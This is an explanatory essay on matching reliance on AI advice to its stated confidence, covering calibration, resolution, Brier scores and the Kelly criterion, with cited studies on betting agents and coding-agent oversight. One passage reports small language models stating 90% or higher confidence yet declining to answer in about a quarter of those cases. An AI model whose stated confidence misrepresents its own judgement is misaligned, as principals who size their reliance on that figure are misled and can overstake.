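# Matching reliance on AI recommendations to the strength of the evidence behind them

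## What does it mean to size reliance on an AI recommendation?

Relying on an AI recommendation means acting on it. Many AI systems that advise people on purchases, treatments, software and much else can attach a probability or a grade of strength to what they recommend. That probability or grade is the system's *stated confidence*, and a recommendation that comes with one is a *graded output*. Whoever receives a graded output can risk more on stronger advice. Gamblers and investors face the same problem of how much to risk, and the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, gives them one exact answer.

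A buyer resells surplus stock on her own account. Suppliers offer her one lot after another, and she can take as much or as little of each as she likes. An AI system estimates how likely each lot is to sell at a profit. It recommends some lots with a 55% chance and others with an 80% chance. For simplicity, assume that every dollar she commits earns a dollar of profit on a good lot and is lost on a bad one. If the AI's estimates are accurate, a dollar earns ten cents on average in the 55% lots and sixty cents in the 80% lots. She must decide how much to put into each. She is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the AI advises and that bears the result.

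Under accept-or-reject reliance, she considers only whether the stated confidence clears a threshold. Both kinds of lot are worth buying, so she treats them alike. Under graded reliance, she also considers how far the confidence is above the threshold, and might put several times as much into an 80% lot as into a 55% one. Some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a surgeon operates. Even then, the person deciding can usually adjust the steps around the decision. The surgeon can order another scan first, or ask a colleague.

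### What the principal puts at risk

A *stake* is what the principal puts at risk by acting on a recommendation, as a share of what they have. Five thousand dollars is a small stake for the buyer if she has $100,000 to spend and a large one if she has $10,000. In many settings the stake isn't measured in money.

In medicine, the stake can be a number of patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on a trial in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The stake grows both in the number of people treated and in the number of prescriptions that no doctor looks at. Because the stages depend on the number of patients, the system's track record sets the stake more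 than its confidence in any one prescription does.

In software work, too, relying on an AI often means leaving checks undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approval entirely in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so many of them had probably changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Of nearly a million actions that AI agents took through Anthropic's public interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, according to classifications by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Someone who can easily undo a mistake has less at stake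 than someone who can't, even when the AI is equally likely to be wrong.

The stake can also be the principal's own judgement. Suppose the buyer expects a lot to fetch $10,000, the AI estimates $14,000, and she settles on $11,000. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. Researchers call this fraction the *weight of advice*, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines as the share of the distance from the first forecast to the recommendation that the revision covers. The higher the weight, the more of any error in the AI's estimate carries over into the buyer's.

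### Break-even probability and edge

Whether to stake anything on a recommendation depends on the *break-even probability*, the chance of success at which acting on it neither gains nor loses on average. This equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. It is 50% when a bad lot loses as much as a good one earns, and about 67% when a bad lot loses twice as much.

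The *edge* is the amount by which the true chance of success exceeds the break-even probability. On even terms, the 55% lots have an edge of 5 percentage points and the 80% lots have an edge of 30. On the harsher terms, the 80% lots keep an edge of about 13 points, but the 55% lots fall about 12 points below break-even. The buyer should therefore not buy the 55% lots on those terms, even though each one is more likely than not to sell at a profit.

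Tests of language models use the same arithmetic in reverse. The examiner picks the break-even probability and sets the penalty to match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is exactly 75% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 if it answers.

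Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave five small open-weight models a fixed version of this choice: 1 point for a correct answer, minus 2 for a wrong one, and 0 for a pass. Break-even is again two-thirds, so a model with a true 90% chance of being right should always answer. The models stated confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed in 26.8% of those cases. A principal who read only the stated number in those cases would have expected a clear gain from answering, even though the model's choice to pass implied that there was none.

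### Calibration and resolution

The edge depends on the true chance of success, but the principal sees only the stated one. *Calibration* is the agreement between the two. If the AI is well calibrated, about 80% of the lots it rates at 80% sell at a profit. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the recommendations into bands by stated confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and actual accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its size. If the AI rates half the lots at 80% and half at 55%, and 70% of the first half and 55% of the second sell at a profit, the gaps are 10 points and 0, and the ECE is 5 points, or 0.05.

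Calibration alone does not help the buyer decide how much to rely on a recommendation. Suppose three advisers rate ten lots, and six of the lots sell at a profit, four of the first five and two of the last five.

| Adviser | Stated confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate adviser | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sorting adviser | 80% on the first five, 40% on the last five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
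| Inflated adviser | 90% on the first five, 50% on the last five | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The base-rate adviser is perfectly calibrated, because it gives each lot a 60% chance of success and 60% of them succeed. But it gives the buyer no reason to put more money into one lot than another. If she puts $1,000 into each of the ten lots, on even terms, she gains $2,000. The sorting adviser is also calibrated, and it puts the last five lots' chance of success below break-even. If she skips those and spreads the same $10,000 over the first five, she gains $6,000.

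*Resolution* measures this difference by how much the true success rate varies with stated confidence. It is the average squared distance between the success rate in each confidence band and the overall success rate. For the sorting adviser, both bands are 20 points from the overall 60%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The base-rate adviser has a single band at exactly 60%, so its resolution is zero.

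The *Brier score* takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. An adviser who states 80% on a lot that comes good scores 0.04 on it, and 0.64 if the lot fails. A decomposition that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy (1973) shows what the average contains:

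Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is an error term. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the success rate in each band. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so it is the same for every adviser, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works band by band. If an adviser states *p* and a share *q* of the lots succeed, the expected squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is miscalibration. The second is the chance variation that remains within the band, and it shrinks as the band's success rate approaches 0 or 1. For the sorting adviser, the second term is 0.16 in one band and 0.24 in the other, which average to the 0.20 in the table.

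The inflated adviser overstates the probability for every lot by ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the reliability term of its Brier score. Its resolution matches the sorting adviser's because it separates the lots in the same way, and its Brier score is still better than that of the perfectly calibrated base-rate adviser. But the Brier score ranks only the forecasts, and a buyer who sized her stakes by the inflated figures would stake too much.

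Researchers who evaluate language models know the weakness of ECE well. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored an estimator that always gave the base rate, 50%, as its confidence. Its ECE was 0.00. Its score on a standard measure of discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, the same as guessing.

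Real models can come close to this. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence, given on a five-step scale and converted into probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate of 28%; in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 50%. A buyer who chose between the two signals by ECE would have picked the worse one for sizing reliance. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and are far less capable than current systems, so the exact numbers may not apply to newer models.

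### How researchers measure reliance

Experiments on how people use AI advice mostly treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these kinds of reliance objectively, and identifies three ways of scoring them.

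Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and the correct answer. Ten used the appropriateness view, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. The remaining two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence made decisions better or worse.

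The first opinion matters because agreement alone doesn't show reliance. If the buyer had already decided to take a particular lot when the AI recommended it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about any case in which person and AI agree from the start. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore had people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. The appropriateness view uses the disagreements to calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If a buyer switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in 6 of 10 of the second,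 her relative AI reliance is 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 0.6.

Very little of this research lets people rely on AI by degrees. Raees and Papangelis count 14 experiments that used yes-or-no decisions and 10 that used a choice among several options, with some using both. One asked for a value, and it was also the only one to report the weight of advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) identifies the weight of advice as the only common measure that extends to answers on a continuous scale. The measured weight can depend on the method, however. In the 69-participant forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, while a model fitted to the final forecasts gave both a weight of 0.55.

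All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations with a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may go back and forth with the model many times, accept one part of an answer and reject another, and never reach a single moment of acceptance. Among other things, they suggest recording whether users verify what they read, for instance by opening the sources, which would directly measure one kind of stake, the checks users leave undone.

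Counting right and wrong acceptances also ignores how much the buyer staked on each. Suppose she follows ten recommendations and eight prove right. If she put $500 into each good lot and $5,000 into each bad one, she has lost $6,000. If she did the reverse, she has gained $39,000. The count is eight out of ten in both cases. Counting by outcome also faults sound decisions. If the 80% lots do turn out good four times in five, a buyer who takes all of them is counted as over-relying on one in five, even though nothing she knew gave her reason to reject it.

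Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address part of this problem in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare a decision with what a rational person would have done with the same information, and they measure errors by the payoff lost. Wrongly taking the AI's answer over one's own therefore matters little if the two were about equally likely to be right, and more as the gap between them widens. They divide the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

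The split changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations brought no improvement. Guo and colleagues calculated that the excess reliance lowered performance very little. Most of the loss came from people accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, which is the human counterpart of poor resolution.

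Even in this framework, the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, and the task fixes what each is worth. But the buyer decides how much to stake, so scoring her reliance would require comparing the stake she chose with the stake her edge justified.

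## How large a stake does a given edge justify?

The buyer knows that an 80% lot deserves more of her money than a 55% lot, but how much more depends on her goal. To maximize her average profit, she would have to put all her money into every lot that has an edge, because each extra dollar raises the average. A single bad lot would then wipe her out. If each lot has a 60% chance of success, she survives ten all-in purchases in a row with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The average stays high only because her money grows 1,024-fold in that rare case. *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games* (Miller, 2025) shows that if each round succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ruin after *N* rounds is 1 − *p*ᴺ, which approaches certainty as *N* grows.

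Staking as little as possible keeps the risk of ruin low, but Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that it also keeps the expected gain low. The Bell Labs scientist John Kelly published the Kelly criterion in 1956. It sets a stake between the smallest and largest possible stakes, with the goal of making wealth grow as fast as possible over many rounds.

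### Deriving the Kelly stake

Suppose the principal stakes the same fraction *f* of her current wealth in every round. Each dollar staked earns *b* dollars if the round succeeds, with probability *p*, and is gone if it fails. A success therefore multiplies her wealth by 1 + *bf*, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After S successes and F failures, in any order, she has

starting wealth × (1 + *bf*)ˢ × (1 − *f*)ᶠ, where the exponents are S and F.

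Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by the number of rounds gives the average growth per round. Over many rounds the share of successes settles at *p*, so the growth rate settles at

g(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

At the best stake, the growth that a slightly larger *f* adds through successes exactly offsets the growth it costs through failures. In symbols, the derivative is zero:

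*pb*/(1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*).

The left side falls as *f* rises and the right side climbs, so they meet only once. Multiplying out gives *pb* − *pbf* = (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*bf*. The terms in *f* add up to *bf*, which leaves

*f*\* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

This is the *Kelly stake*. If it comes out negative, the right stake is zero. On even terms *b* is 1, and the formula becomes 2*p* − 1. It can also be written with the break-even probability *c*, which equals 1/(1 + *b*):

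*f*\* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

The Kelly stake is the edge divided by the largest edge possible on those terms, which is the edge if success were certain. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, reaches an equivalent result by treating each bet as a ticket that costs *c* and pays $1 if the event occurs.

For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 20% of the player's money. The growth rate is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201, or about 2% a round. The average gain of 4% a round overstates what a typical player gets, because a win and a loss together leave her with 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of what she had. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculated the results for 300 flips of a 60% coin, starting with $25 and staking 20% each time. The median final sum is $10,504, but a few extremely lucky runs raise the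 mean to about $3.2 million.

| True chance of success | Kelly stake on even terms | Growth per round on even terms | Rounds to double on even terms | Kelly stake if a failure loses twice what a success earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | about 3,500 | 0 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.5% | 138 | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 34 | 0 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.6% | 8 | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 44% | 2 | 70% |

On even terms, the stake at 90% is forty times the stake at 51%, and growth rises even faster. Doubling a small edge doubles the stake and roughly quadruples the growth, as the rows for 55% and 60% show. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the strongest recommendations. A buyer with $100,000 who considers one lot at a time should put $10,000 into a 55% lot and $60,000 into an 80% lot. If a bad lot loses twice what a good one earns, she should put $40,000 into the 80% lot and nothing into the 55%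 lot.

### The gambler with a private wire

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel carries information, but the rate had a clear practical meaning only for messages in a suitable code. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) looked for a meaning that needed no code. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. The teams are evenly matched, so the bets pay even money.

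If the wire never errs, it carries one bit per game, and the gambler bets everything and doubles his money each game. If the wire is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p*, he should bet the fraction *q* − *p* of his capital. His capital then grows by 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + *q* log₂ *q* doublings per game, which is Shannon's rate for that wire. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, so the gambler needs about 34 games (1/0.029) to double his money.

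An AI adviser corresponds to the wire. Kelly wrote that the channel could be "the totality of inside information available to the investor". He also extended the result beyond even-money bets. Whenever the odds match how often each outcome occurs, the extra growth equals the mutual information between message and outcome, the amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

The base-rate adviser in the previous section sends the same message for every lot, so it provides no information and adds no growth at fair odds. The sorting adviser, which separated lots with an 80% success rate from lots with a 40% success rate, would add about 9% growth a round if the buyer could bet for or against each lot at odds that reflect the 60% base rate. When success rates stay close to the base rate, this extra growth is roughly proportional to resolution.

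Where other people set the prices, the adviser must also know something that the prices don't already reflect. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) restates Kelly's result to show that the growth rate is the market's distance from the true probabilities minus the adviser's distance from them. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Even a good forecaster therefore earns nothing if the market forecasts better. In the paper's test, five AI models bet through a simulated season of English football. All five lost money on average, from 8% of the starting sum for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. The main cause was that the models' forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, though poor control of stakes made many losses worse. The odds also included a margin of about 5.3%, which a bettor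 has to overcome to make a profit.

The formula can then recommend large stakes on the wrong bets, because the apparent edge is widest where the adviser disagrees most with the price. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four AI agents that bet on the tournament's 104 matches. The profit came from bets that agreed with the market, except that one agent, Grok, also made money on the only five bets it placed against it. Claude bet against the market 58% of the time, tended to stake more on those bets, and was the only agent to finish with a loss. The larger stakes would have been sound if its claimed edges had been real. Newer models may forecast better, but they will have a real edge only if their forecasts are more accurate than the market price.

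### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly criterion for decades, though he accepted its mathematics. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971, reprinted 2011), he agreed that the strategy makes it "virtually certain" that an investor ends up richer over a long sequence. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he wrote that the Kelly investor would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he denied that this gave him a reason to change his tastes.

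Maximising growth means maximising the average logarithm of wealth, which is right for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. Dubach points out in *Bet Sizing at the Frontier* that such a person is indifferent to a coin flip that would either double or halve everything she owns. For the buyer, that is a flip between $200,000 and $50,000. Most people would refuse it, and for them the Kelly stake is too high.

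*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes three investors Samuelson used to illustrate the disagreement. Each can hold cash or a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its value. Dick, who values wealth by its logarithm, puts half his money into the stock. Harriet is more cautious and values wealth *w* at −1/*w*, so she puts in two-ninths. Tom is bolder and values wealth at its square root, so he puts in everything. All three agree on the probabilities and the payoffs, and none is making a mistake. Each should stake the same share however many rounds remain, so repeating the bet doesn't bring their stakes closer together.

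Ziemba defends the Kelly criterion but grants Samuelson's points. He cites a simulation in which investors placed 700 successive bets, each with an average gain of 14% on the money staked. Over 1,000 runs starting with $1,000, full Kelly stakes produced a median of $17,269. The final sum exceeded $100,000 in 166 runs, but was only $18 in the worst. Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed that under certain conditions the Kelly investor eventually pulls ahead of a rival for good. Markowitz thought it fair to say that this investor does better in the long run, but added that someone with a finite life and bills to pay need not prefer the Kelly criterion.

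The Kelly stake's long-run advantage can also take a very long time to show. By Thorp's figures, after 10,000 flips of a coin that wins 51% of the time, someone who stakes the Kelly 2% has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1% or 3%.

Samuelson's objection therefore defeats the claim that one stake is correct for everybody, but it does much less to undermine the idea that stakes should rise with confidence. Whelan shows that under any form of risk aversion, the best stake is zero when the edge is zero and rises with the probability of success. By his formula, Harriet would stake about 1%, 5%, 10%, 21% and 50% at the five probabilities in the table. She always stakes less than the Kelly investor, but her stakes rise just as steadily. They are not a fixed fraction of the Kelly stakes, since at the highest probability she stakes 50%, while half the Kelly stake of 80%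 would be 40%.

### One-off, irreversible and capped decisions

Kelly wrote that his theory requires the gambler to be able to reinvest his profits and vary how much he bets. In his example of a case where the first condition fails, a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should then bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because his winnings can't compound and he gains nothing by holding part of the dollar back.

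Many uses of AI advice resemble the weekly dollar bet, in that gains from one decision can't be staked on the next. In the Utah trial of AI-written acne prescriptions, a good result for one patient gives no one capital to stake on the next. A large company that buys thousands of small lots is in a similar position because each lot is tiny relative to its wealth. If the Kelly stake is 20% of its wealth and the whole lot costs 0.01%, it should buy the whole lot. In such cases, accepting or rejecting each recommendation outright works well, and relying by degrees needs some other justification, such as harm that grows faster than the number of mistakes.

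Targets and deadlines change the stake too. In Thorp's extreme example, a player who must double her money with one round left has to stake all of it. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies a less extreme version in statistics, where researchers can treat accumulating evidence as a gambler's growing wealth. Suppose a player has a 60% coin, ten rounds left and a target of 20 times her money. If she bets the Kelly stake of 20% each round, she cannot reach the target, because even ten wins would multiply her money by only 6.2. The paper gives conditions under which a player in this position does better by staking more than Kelly, and other conditions under which a player close to the target does better by staking less.

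A cap on winnings also makes the exact stake less important. Haghani and Dewey simulated a 60% coin game that started with $25 and paid at most $250. Players who staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% all had about a 95% chance of reaching the cap. At 5% or 40%, the chance was about 70%.

The bets in a series don't have to be alike, which partly answers the objection that important decisions come only once. Thorp notes that when the probability changes from one bet to the next, the best policy is still to use the Kelly stake for each. Someone who buys a car, changes jobs and invests her savings makes three different decisions, but all three may draw on the same wealth.

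The growth rate can serve as a test for an all-or-nothing decision. Suppose the buyer must either take a lot that costs half her wealth or leave it, on even terms. The break-even probability is 50%, but g(0.5) is positive only when the chance of success is above 63%. If the lot costs 80% of her wealth, she needs 73%. If it costs 1%, she needs only 50.25%. The calculation can't account for a loss that she could never recover from, or one that no sum of money could make good.

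### Recommendations that share an error

The stakes in the table assume one bet at a time. When several recommendations arrive together, the right total stake depends on whether they tend to fail together. Thorp works out the case of two independent bets. If each has a 60% chance of winning at even money, the best stakes are about 19% each, or 38% in total. If the two bets always win or lose together, they are one bet, and the total should be 20%.

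Recommendations from a single AI model can fail together because they rest on the same judgement. Suppose that every day the AI gives each of a hundred lots a 60% chance of selling at a profit. On four days in five it reads the market correctly, and three-quarters of the lots sell at a profit. On the fifth day it misreads demand, and none do. Its confidence is well calibrated over time, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so a calibration test that pooled the days would not detect these joint failures.

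If the lots were independent, the buyer could spread nearly all her money over them, but here that would ruin her on the first bad day. Each dollar she stakes gains about 50 cents on a good day and is lost on a bad one, so the growth rate is 0.8 ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*), where *f* is now the fraction of her money staked across all the lots. The growth rate is highest when she stakes 40% of her money, or 0.4% per lot.

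Asking other models for a second opinion helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth is

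*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which gives 2.2 for this panel. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a very large panel with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten open-weight models, which made them worth 3.5 independent judges even when they were unanimous.

Picking better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among models that were individually accurate, and among those from the same developer. These three papers compare different models on the same questions. To set her total stake, the buyer would need to know how much one model's errors cluster across different recommendations, which the papers don't measure.

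### What carries over to ordinary decisions

A risk-averse person considering a single bet should stake nothing without an edge, unless the bet offsets a loss elsewhere, as insurance does. Kelly noticed that a gambler who bets on several outcomes of one event may likewise do well to include some with a negative expected return.

Conversely, a real edge usually justifies some stake. In Samuelson's early paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam defines a coward as someone who refuses to bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. Samuelson corrected this to someone who refuses a sufficiently small bet of that kind. A cautious principal can therefore act on weak but favourable advice in a small way, if the decision allows it.

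The rule "a larger edge, a larger stake" holds despite Samuelson's objection, and it requires less information than the formula. Dubach quotes the economist Richard Zeckhauser's maxim that when nobody can put a number on the odds, the larger your advantage, the greater the share of your capital you should risk. To follow it, the principal only has to know which recommendations have the larger edge, and these may not be the ones with the higher confidence. A recommendation with 80% confidence and a 78% break-even point justifies a Kelly stake of 9%, while one with 30% confidence and a 20% break-even point justifies 12.5%.

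The rule "never everything" is less universal, since Tom would break it and so would a player who must double her money in one round. But it is hard to dispute for anyone who intends to keep betting. Kelly's gambler bets all he has only when the wire is never wrong, and 100% confidence in an AI's recommendation likewise means that it cannot be wrong.

The exact percentages carry over least well because they depend on a taste for risk that few people share, and on a single pool of wealth that grows and shrinks by multiplication. Effort and unchecked code don't behave that way. The percentages also require the true probability, which Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, call the most limiting assumption in applying the theory to real bets. The buyer has only the AI's stated probability. If the AI states 70% when the true chance is 60%, the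 formula gives a stake of 40% of her wealth instead of 20%.

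## What does overstated confidence cost?

Suppose every lot the buyer considers has a true 55% chance of selling at a profit, and she gains or loses an amount equal to her stake. She buys one lot at a time and uses the Kelly formula to stake a fraction *f* = 2*p* − 1 of her money, taking the AI's stated confidence as *p*. Her expected log growth per lot is 0.55 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.45 ln(1 − *f*). The last column of the table gives her typical wealth after 100 lots, meaning her wealth if exactly 55 of them sell at a profit.

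| Stated confidence | Stake | Growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 lots, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | +0.0038 | 1.46 |
| 55% | 10% | +0.0050 | 1.65 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.045 | 0.01 |

If she starts with $100,000 and the AI is accurate, she typically ends with about $165,000. If the AI overstates the chance by five percentage points, she ends roughly where she began. If it overstates by 15 points, she typically ends with about $1,100, even though every lot she bought had a positive expected profit. Her average final wealth across all possible outcomes would still be about 50 times the starting sum.

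The damage comes from how she sizes her stakes. If she had put a fixed 10% of her money into every lot rated above 50%, she would typically have ended with $165,000 in all four cases. Scaling stakes to stated confidence increases her gains when the grades are accurate, but it also leads her to stake too much when they are inflated.

### Why overbetting costs more than underbetting

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, use a simple approximation for even-money bets whose chance of success is near 50%. If *d* is the edge, growth per round is about

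2*fd* − *f*²/2.

The first term is the average gain, and the second is the growth lost to ups and downs. Growth peaks at the Kelly stake, *f* = 2*d*, where it equals 2*d*². Staking *k* times the Kelly stake gives *k*(2 − *k*) times that peak growth. Half the Kelly stake and one and a half times the Kelly stake therefore each give three-quarters of the peak growth, while twice the Kelly stake gives none. At a stated 70%, the buyer bets four times the Kelly stake, and her money shrinks nearly nine times as fast as it would have grown at the Kelly stake (the approximation gives eight).

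Small errors in either direction thus reduce growth by about the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. Large overstatements, however, can do more harm than large understatements. If the AI understates the buyer's chances, the worst she can do is stake nothing and miss out on growth of 0.005 a round, whereas her losses from overstatement have no such limit. Ziemba therefore warns that the Kelly strategy is dangerous for investors whose estimates are wrong, and can bankrupt them.

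It takes less overstatement to wipe out the gains from weak advice than from strong advice. If the AI rates the 80% lots at 90%, the buyer stakes 80% of her money instead of 60% and still keeps about three-quarters of the possible growth. The AI would have to state about 96% before the growth disappeared. If it overstates the 55% lots by the same ten points, rating them at 65%, her money shrinks by about 1.6% a round.

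Aldous and Bruss show that the loss also grows with the square of the error in many decisions outside betting. The payoff curve is nearly flat around the best action, so a slightly wrong action loses very little. Their example of an all-or-nothing choice is booking an outdoor or indoor wedding venue months ahead. A wrong estimate of the chance of rain does no harm unless it and the true chance fall on opposite sides of break-even, the chance at which both venues are equally good. If they do, the loss depends on how far the true chance is from break-even. Larger errors lead to the wrong choice more often and increase the loss when they do, so the average loss again grows with the square of the error. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, for which squared error is the wrong measure.

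### Errors that average out still cost growth

An AI can be right on average and still cause overbetting. If its error on a lot is *x*, the buyer stakes 2(*d* + *x*), and the approximation becomes

growth ≈ 2(*d*² − *x*²).

Lost growth depends on the square of the error, so an overstatement on one lot and an equal understatement on the next don't cancel. Suppose the AI randomly rates half of the 55% lots at 60% and the other half at 50%. Its average rating is exactly right, but the buyer stakes 20% of her money on the lots rated at 60% and nothing on those rated at 50%, and neither group earns her any growth. This unbiased error, which is as large as her edge, costs her as much as a constant five-point overstatement.

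In general, if the errors average zero and have standard deviation *t*, average growth is 2(*d*² − *t*²), which is zero when *t* equals *d*. This assumes that the principal bets against an outcome when the AI puts the chance below break-even. The buyer can only decline a lot, so she avoids the worst mistakes. If her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the edge, she gets about 24% of the growth she would have had with accurate figures, according to Aldous and Bruss's formula for this case.

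Uncertainty about individual lots doesn't change the best stake if the AI's ratings are right on average. Suppose that half the lots rated at 60% have a true chance of 50% and the other half 70%. The AI can't tell them apart, but 60% of them sell at a profit, so the rating is calibrated. Growth at a fixed stake depends only on the average chance, so the best stake is still 20%. Simulations in *Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) roughly support this. When the chance of winning an even-money bet varied around 70% with a standard deviation of five points, the best stake fell from 40% to 38%, whereas under the formula it would have stayed at 40%.

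Readers argued over this distinction in response to the online essay *Never Go Full Kelly*, which recommends smaller stakes for anyone unsure of the true probability. A commenter replied that someone whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time should correct the forecasts and then stake the full Kelly amount. The essay's author answered that being calibrated isn't the same as being right. That is true, but it concerns resolution, and poor resolution leads to missed growth rather than overbetting. Overbetting requires forecasts that are too high for the bets a person actually makes, so the commenter's argument holds as long as the forecasts stay calibrated for those bets.

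### Large stated edges are often large errors

A good average record doesn't guarantee that the recommendations the buyer acts on are accurate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high.

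The same happens to the buyer if she takes only the AI's top picks. Suppose all lots have a true 55% chance and the AI's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points. The top tenth of its ratings then average about 64%. If she buys only those lots and stakes about 28% of her wealth on each, after 100 lots she typically has about 0.3 times what she started with.

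Considering every lot doesn't solve the problem, because she still selects among them when she sizes her stakes by stated edge. In the earlier example, where the AI rated 55% lots at 60% or 50%, she staked money only on lots that the AI had overrated. Bets against a market price carry a similar risk, as with the AI agent that lost money on the 2026 World Cup.

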